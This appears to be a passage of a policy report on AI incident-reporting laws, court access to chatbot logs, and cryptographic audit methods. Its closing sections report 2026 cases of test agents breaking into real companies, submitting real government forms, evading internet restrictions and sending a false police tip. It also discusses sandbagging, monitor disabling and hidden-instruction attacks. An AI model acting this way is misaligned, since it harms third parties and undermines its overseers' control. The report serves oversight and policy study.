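Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and an authority can obtain them by a reasoned request. After an incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The company therefore still holds the records, but the law limits its freedom to delete, withhold or alter them.

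These rules are not yet in operation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The bank still described the Commission's guidance on incidents as a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists serious-incident reporting among the high-risk duties with a grace period. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

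The Digital Omnibus changed one recipient of reports. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence must report directly to that Office. Those systems include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a large developer may eventually send both kinds of report to the AI Office.

European authorities must protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. Data protection law still applies to any personal data involved, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A duty to report an incident therefore does not give blanket permission to send an authority every conversation connected with it.

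### California and New York

California passed the first American state law of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier" models, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and has been in force since 1 January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

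- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

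Stealing a copy of a frontier model would trigger the first of these only if someone was hurt. Only the clause on deception covers an event before any harm, and the developer has to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

New York adopted the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends the reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

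| | EU: general-purpose models with systemic risk | EU: high-risk systems | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same harms, without the code's addition | A critical safety incident | The same as California |
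| Deadline | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from knowing or reasonably believing that an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule |
| Recipient | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | National authority, or the AI Office for systems under its exclusive competence | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, any suitable authority | Office within the Department of Financial Services; the same rule for imminent danger |
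| What the company hands over | Under the code: timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, root cause, fixes | Details of the system, what went wrong and the likely cause; logs on request | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use | The same as California |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and delete data they no longer need | The same | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
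| Onward sharing | Between the Commission and national authorities, in confidence | National authorities notify the Commission immediately | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, where the reports stay exempt |

In both states, a developer could comply by reporting only a date, a reason, a short description and whether internal use was involved. This fits the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to begin with narrow criteria, and it leaves the state with little information that could leak. But an official who doubted the description would have nothing to check it against. The texts require developers to keep some unredacted information for five years, but only if they have blacked out parts of documents they must publish, such as their safety frameworks. The reporting sections do not require developers to keep agent transcripts or conversations.

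Deadlines make this gap worse. Suppose a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and discovers an incident 20 days after it happened. California's deadline falls on day 35, when the conversations may already be gone. New York's falls on day 23, which leaves an official a week to ask for them.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Only authorised staff may read these summaries, and the company keeps the full evaluation results. Information can also reach the government through employees, since SB 53 forbids developers to punish them for telling California's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public.

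The public will see almost none of these reports. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, both developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence through the state's portal. CalMatters (2025) notes that legislators and the governor can receive the reports, though trade secrets may be redacted. From 2027, Cal OES must also send them an anonymized yearly summary. New York's yearly reports begin in 2028. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that agencies might share anonymous findings with other developers who could benefit. SB 53 lists only public bodies as recipients, so California's scheme, unlike NASA's, has no provision for warning one company's engineers about a specific failure at another.

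California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, but they differ on whether the state would still receive reports. Under the California text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal rule need not require developers to send anything to the state, so California could stop receiving reports. New York would require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they sent it to the federal government.

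### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

None of these laws makes a public authority the ordinary holder of user conversations. Authorities or a company's opponents can still obtain them, as a copyright case against OpenAI showed. The New York Times sued the company in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers argued that ChatGPT reproduced their articles and that the logs of its answers would show how often.

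On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. It now had to keep them indefinitely, even if they had nothing to do with newspapers. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, since OpenAI had no logs to preserve for them. OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The general duty ended on 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving those of certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

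The publishers also wanted to read logs. They had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. This resembled Sentinel's method, except that the defendant would run the search. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Even conversations without any copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

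Stein affirmed the decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought Wang had protected it sufficiently by limiting the sample, requiring identifying details to be removed and relying on a court order that restricted who could see the logs. The sample was at most 0.2% of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, but it still contained 20 million conversations from users who were not parties to the case.

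As in Singapore, a general legal power was enough to obtain the records because somebody held them. But in this case a private company held them and fought the order, and private litigants, rather than the police, obtained the data. Leaving records with developers therefore protects users from a standing government archive, but much less from a court order.

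## 2020 to 2026: checking a developer without taking its data

If the court had accepted OpenAI's offer to search its own ChatGPT logs, the publishers would have had to trust the company's search. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways for an outsider to check such a computation without receiving the data. As with DP-3T's matching on the phone, the computation runs where the data is held, and only the result is shared. Because a developer may gain from a wrong result, it also has to provide evidence that the result is correct.

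### A safety test inside an enclave

Auditors are reluctant to give a developer their test questions, because the developer could train its model to pass. Developers are reluctant to give auditors a model's weights, because a leak would give the model away. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running the test in a trusted execution environment, so that neither side sees the other's material. Their procedure has five steps:

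1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The enclave starts from a public program and generates a fresh pair of keys. The processor issues an attestation, a signed statement that identifies this program and includes the enclave's public key.
3. The auditor and the developer check the signature against the hardware vendor's key and compare the program's fingerprint with the version they have inspected. The auditor then encrypts the test code and questions, and the developer encrypts the weights, so that only the enclave can read them.
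4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in an isolated compartment, in case someone has hidden malicious code in the model or the test. Only an overall score comes out.
5. A second attestation ties the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer can later serve the model to the public from another enclave, which runs the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply carries an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record to prove in court which model was driving.

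They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. Nitro enclaves have limited memory and use ordinary processors rather than the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so the team had to round the model's weights to 4 bits each. The rounded model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU. The enclave can attest that it made the rounded model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

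The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with 8 minutes and $0.12 on the GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Most of the overhead came from the ordinary processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs with built-in enclaves. In 2025 these enclaves could not yet span several GPUs, as the largest models require.

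Everyone must trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken other vendors' enclaves using malicious interrupts, tampered memory and physical side effects of the computation. The parties could repeat the test on several vendors' hardware and let each reader decide which attestation to believe. That would make a false score harder to pass off, but the weights or the questions could leak from more places, since one broken enclave is enough.

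An attestation also cannot show that the test was worth running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar system for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. An applicant who appeals could use the attestation to confirm that the approved model applied the approved rubric to her unaltered application, but not to learn whether her score was fair. An enclave would likewise issue a valid attestation for a safety test that missed the main danger, or for a test on which the model deliberately underperformed.

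### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a statement about hidden data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. To make one, a developer first rewrites a computation, C, as a long series of additions and multiplications. It then proves that it knows secret values w for which

C(x, w) = y

where x is the public input and y the public output. For a language model, x could be a prompt, y the reply and w the weights. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights beforehand and the proof covers that fingerprint too, so the developer cannot use a different model for the occasion.

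Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, give the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the model it declared. The bank sends a proof, a key for checking it, and fingerprints of the model and the approved inputs, but keeps the model and its customers' data. In the researchers' tests on a tiny model with 110 parameters, making a proof took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the calculation. Checking it took about 0.15 seconds. Because the auditor can check the proof months later without contacting the bank, the researchers recommend this method for occasional audits of single decisions. For a constant stream of decisions, they prefer enclaves, or proofs for a random sample.

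The computation needed for proofs about large models fell sharply in 2026. In April, Bicakci still judged that proofs took too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion. Anthropic said it aimed to let users confirm that a reply came from the model they were promised, and suggested that such proofs might also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a rival system for models with about 30 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides figures for an older system, zkLLM, which can be used for comparison.

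| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues | Income classifier, 110 parameters | 0.6 seconds for one result | 33 KB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 KB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |
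| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial-style server needs to read the same text. The baselines differ, so these figures don't rank the two systems. No company would prove every reply at that speed, but an auditor rarely needs every reply. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, proofs for 500 disputed replies of that length would cost $32. However, Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

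AI models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests it handles at once. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the company's usual model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Song objects that an honest company may then be unable to prove a reply that its real model produced. Solberg proposes that the company serve the whole-number version to customers, and he built a server that does this. With 32 requests at once, it generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

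Song's own system checks the real model instead, by proving a random sample of its calculations to within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, then k random samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

With the threshold σ set at one half and 105 samples, the chance of escaping detection is 2^−105. Even a company that could try 2^64 times would have less than one chance in a trillion of succeeding. The threshold is the weakness, because at this default setting a company could do just under half of the work wrongly on every reply and still pass. Lowering it to a tenth requires 691 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. Song has so far timed a full proof only on a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, where it took 450 seconds.

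The check in this group that needs the least computation also relies on sampling. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to every intermediate value of a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then opens only a few of the values for inspection. The opened part includes some of the model's weights, so each check reveals a little of a secret model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training rather than use and reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes up to about 130 seconds and covers a challenge of 512 tokens, which is a tiny part of any training run.

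For incident work, the most important limit is what a proof covers. By default, FlashProve proves only the token that follows a given stretch of text. Solberg, whose system covers the whole reply, points out that a FlashProve user can't tell a reply that someone cut short from one that was short to begin with. The gap is larger for agents, because existing proofs cover one run of a language model and leave out its tools, as Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe. A company could invent the result of a web search or a database query, feed it to the model and then correctly prove how the model responded. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee that the output of outside tools is true. A proof could therefore show whether a particular model wrote a harmful command, but not whether the file that prompted it ever existed.

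A proof about one model also does not show that the company uses that model every day. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and compare it to Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently during official tests. They suggest closing the gap with attestations from the running service, signed logs of which model it loads, or a chain of hashes covering every input and output.

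### Questions sent to the data

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has built a general system for remote queries. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), a researcher proposes a question to a model's owner, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems. The FDA's Sentinel works similarly with medical records. OpenMined can add enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, which let the researcher verify that the approved program ran.

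The most relevant pilot involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They used OpenMined's software on GPUs with built-in enclaves so that each side could protect its own material during an evaluation. The pilot showed that a leading developer and a government could agree on this arrangement and make it work. But *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that, as of January 2026, such tests had covered only small systems outside production, so the pilot did not show that the arrangement could handle the logs of a service that millions of people use.

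The weak point is the owner's approval, because a company that can reject questions can steer an inquiry away from problems. OpenAI could have done this when it agreed on the questions with its outside investigators beforehand. A regulator could reduce this power by listing questions that developers must always answer, or by letting an independent person rule on refusals.

Some refusals would be justified, because harmless-looking answers can combine to reveal a secret. Suppose an auditor asks how many sessions involved an attempt to switch off a monitor, and the answer is 41. She then asks the same question but excludes one hospital's account, and the answer is 40. She now knows that one such session took place at that hospital. Differential privacy, one of the techniques in OpenMined's toolkit, prevents this by adding a small random error to each answer. The error hardly matters in a count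 of 40,000, but it can hide a single rare event that an auditor is looking for.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A correct program gives a false answer if someone has altered the data. A hash commitment guards against this. The developer computes a short fingerprint of a record and deposits it with an outsider. Anyone who later receives the record can recompute the fingerprint and check that the two match. The outsider learns almost nothing about the record from the fingerprint.

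One deposit can cover a whole log if the developer arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree. Take a log with eight entries. The developer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root, and deposits only the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it supplies the entry and three hashes:

- the hash of entry 4
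- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the deposited root, all without seeing any other entry.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A standard hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof takes 960 bytes.

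A log is append-only if its keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove earlier ones without detection. When the developer deposits a new root each day, another short proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. Auditors must also compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest developer could keep two logs and show them to different auditors.

A developer that keeps an append-only log can still delete a user's conversation and retain only its fingerprint, which shows that an entry existed and when. If the fingerprint is a hash of the message alone, anyone could identify a short or predictable message by hashing likely messages until one matched. Song's design adds a secret random value to each item before hashing it, so such guessing is useless once the developer deletes that value along with the conversation. An auditor who arrives after the deletion can tell from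 the log that evidence is missing, but nobody can recover the transcript from the fingerprint.

The same technique could make a developer's redactions checkable. Bicakci's system hashes an application as it arrived and again after removing hidden text, and it lists the suspicious content it found. A developer could similarly log hashes of the complete and redacted versions of an agent transcript. If a court or regulator later obtained the complete version, it could check what the developer had redacted.

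### Entries that nobody made

None of this shows that a log is complete. If a developer never records a session, or runs it on a machine that doesn't write to the log, every proof about the remaining entries will still be valid. Likewise, a remote query counts only the sessions in the data, and an enclave tests only the model someone loaded into it.

Customers can help an auditor find sessions that the developer left out of its log. Suppose each customer's software keeps a fingerprint of every session as a receipt, and the auditor checks a random sample of these receipts against the log. If the developer has left out 1% of sessions, a sample of 300 receipts will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if it has left out only the three most damaging sessions in a million, the same sample has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. A harmed customer who still has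 her receipt is a much better check than random sampling. However, customers have no receipts for the developer's internal tests, where many near misses happen.

To find what a developer has left out, auditors have to look for traces that would be hard to hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compute accounting, or tracking a company's processor use to spot undisclosed training runs and other large jobs. It also recommends random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels and rewards for employees who report omissions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do. Compute accounting can reveal a hidden training run that occupied thousands of processors for weeks, but a single agent session uses too little computing power for its omission to be noticeable.

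### Why investigators read transcripts

Each of these methods answers a question set in advance. Contact tracing suited this approach because the question was the same for every phone, namely whether it had been near a patient for long enough. Safety benchmarks and limits on training can also be set in advance. An incident investigation usually begins with only an unexpected result, so investigators may not yet know what to ask.

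If an AI agent used by an accounting firm deleted a client's records, the regulator could ask how often agents had deleted files against instructions, and the developer could truthfully reply that this agent had followed its instructions. But someone reading the transcript might notice that the instruction came from a sentence hidden in an invoice, twenty steps earlier, and that the agent mistook it for a message from its user. The regulator could then ask how many other sessions opened that invoice. An investigator had to read one full transcript to find that question, but the developer can answer it with a count, without showing anyone the other customers' sessions.

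AI may reduce how much people have to read. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions AI-written summaries of information that is too sensitive to share directly. A model inside an enclave could read every transcript, follow up anything odd and release only a report. By late 2026 the best models were probably capable enough to help with this. But the regulator would still have to decide whether to believe the report, and an attestation would show only which model wrote it. The transcripts could also mislead the model, since text that manipulated the first agent might manipulate the one investigating it. Bicakci treats hidden instructions as a serious risk even in grant applications, and regards defences against them as unfinished. A human investigator would want to read at least the passages behind the report's main conclusions.

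### How much auditors must see

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit. Access increases with each level, and each level includes what the lower ones provide. The dates are estimates made in January 2026.

| Level | What auditors must see | What they could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of the model, through an interface, with and without safety filters; its chains of thought; a small amount of internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
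| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; past incidents; the full safety argument; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | The internals of every model; training data; detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin; internal messages about safety; any system or decision they choose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
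| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs across all systems; weights and live settings; the hardware and buildings, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The first level would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the second $1 million or more, and the third and fourth several million dollars a year. The report recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from wider access, but the table is specific enough for a sceptic to question whether an audit needs each item.

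Cryptography does not replace access at any level in the table. Its role grows at the third and fourth levels, where auditors also see almost everything, because they are looking for deliberate deception and need to know that the logs are genuine. At lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. An enclave test or a zero-knowledge proof is useful at any level because it can establish a single fact even about a company that nobody trusts, but auditors still have to work out which facts to check.

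Auditors can examine a great deal of evidence without taking custody of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that different team members examine different parts of the evidence so that no one person sees it all. Financial advisers use similar arrangements when one company considers buying another. When an AI audit works this way, the developer keeps the only copy, so auditors have to rely on it to preserve the transcripts until they have finished reading them.

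## July to December 2026: incidents test the arrangements

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had server logs of what the agents did on its machines, and OpenAI had transcripts showing the agents' task and how they went about it. No one else had a clear legal right to either set of records.

### Server logs and agent transcripts

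According to *The Courtesy Regime*, by the Substack writer harmoniousdiscourse, the intrusion was part of a campaign that ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had gone through a log of more than 17,000 events, worked out a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It had also told the police. But it did not know which model had driven the agents. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

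Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. If the commercial services had accepted the requests, another AI company would have received a copy of the evidence.

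On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and that OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team had also noticed anomalous activity. OpenAI later conceded in a technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Both companies had signs of the same event, but only OpenAI could connect them to a particular test.

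The two sets of records also covered different facts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what policymakers needed to know. Hugging Face could say when the intruder arrived, what it reached and how long the company took to remove it. Only OpenAI could say how secure its test environment was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether anything similar had happened before. Those answers from OpenAI determine whether the incident was mainly a badly built test or a warning about how such models will behave elsewhere.

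OpenAI released its account of the incident gradually. It contributed to a 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to publish more. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check its account of what the models had done in its own and Hugging Face's networks. OpenAI had also asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

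Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics asked why AI companies gave such work to small, little-known research groups instead of established incident response firms. In this case, OpenAI had also hired an established firm. The terms the investigators worked under mattered more than their reputation, because OpenAI held the transcripts and had agreed on the researchers' questions in advance.

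An open-weight model would have left a bigger gap, because its developer never receives a transcript when someone runs it on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The people behind such a worm would not come forward after five days, and investigators would have only the victims' logs.

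### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September brief from the think tank GovAI. Three of the four kinds of event in California's law require physical harm or enormous damage, and the intrusion had caused neither, so only the fourth, which concerns deception, could have applied.

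Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions. The model must use deception against its developer to get around controls. They doubted that this condition was met, because the agents may have used every means available without hiding anything. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it, which was arguably the case, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. Finally, the event must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which they thought hardest to establish when nobody was hurt and the losses were limited.

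OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, but it still meant to keep the agents off the internet, and they got around that restriction. So harmoniousdiscourse is only half right to argue in *The Courtesy Regime* that the clause could not apply because OpenAI had switched off the relevant controls itself.

A developer would have to study the transcripts to decide whether its model had used deception, and a state official would need to see them too to check that decision. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes companies establish such facts before they report, although reports are meant to uncover them. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition, which takes effect at the start of 2027, as does New York's law. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition.

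OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office of the intrusion, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the intrusion arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

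In October 2026, The Next Web reported another argument, that the Act does not cover internal testing because it exempts research. This argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office settled none of these points, so another company could adopt the narrowest reading of the Act and not report a similar incident.

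### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test records. According to harmoniousdiscourse, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have had internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, though their servers may well have logged them. Anthropic had still not managed to contact one of the organisations.

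Random checks by an auditor would probably have missed these incidents too. Anthropic found them because it knew what to look for. One incident involved four runs. If the three involved six in total, an auditor who read 300 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had just over a 1% chance of finding any of the six.

Anthropic's judgement of the incidents also changed. In July it blamed the test set-up and its own operations and did not regard the incidents as failures of alignment, meaning failures to make a model act as its developers intend. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covered a fourth case. It now judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems around them were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. A regulator with only the July summary could not have reached the September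 conclusion itself.

More disclosures followed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the episode had never compromised its systems. Another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

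| Incident | When it happened | When someone detected it | When someone reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face: the week of 13 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI, naming its models: 21 July |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October to the government; October to the public |
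| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a short reporting deadline would have made little difference. New York's 72-hour reporting period would not have started until late September. Keeping the transcripts mattered more, because Anthropic could not have found the tip in late September if it had deleted its test records after 30 days.

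In other cases the company knew about an incident but delayed reporting it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

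Government testers also recorded 19 unsanctioned events in a British evaluation that began on 25 July. OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for two and that the rest involved another company's models. As harmoniousdiscourse points out, nobody had publicly named that company by early August, so it avoided the bad press that OpenAI and Anthropic received for disclosing incidents.

### Washington asks for reports and evidence

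In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy on advanced AI. After Anthropic's disclosures that month, the task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force used its first formal meeting to put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials.

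Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires such reports, so the demand seems to have rested mainly on political pressure. The leading developers had already signed a White House accord in September committing them to four layers of controls and audits. The choice of Michael raises the question of function creep, because a report about an agent that broke into a company also describes a capability that a defence department might want to use. A reporting process designed in that department would need rules on who else may read the reports and why.

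On 16 October, NIST's centre for advanced AI (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published the government's most detailed advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents.

The guidance defines a "control incident" as a case where an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that breaks its operator's limits on the task or undermines human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, so it is far broader than the state laws. The visa applications would probably qualify, although they injured nobody and involved no hacking.

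The agencies' descriptions of control incidents are not fully consistent. In its press statement of 20 October, NSA (2026) described them as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the statement could leave out a case that the guidance would include, such as an agent that disabled a monitor but never left the laboratory.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If someone hides instructions in a document and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. Investigators usually need the transcript to tell whether an action was instructed. Hugging Face could not have known from its server logs whether a criminal had ordered the attack or the agents had chosen it to pursue some other goal. Even basic classification of an incident can therefore depend on the developer.

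Several of the ten practices concern records. Companies should collect, retain and analyse evidence, coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the agencies want developers to reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. The guidance also creates channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the guidance, developers should also set up channels for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face if it had known which developer to contact.

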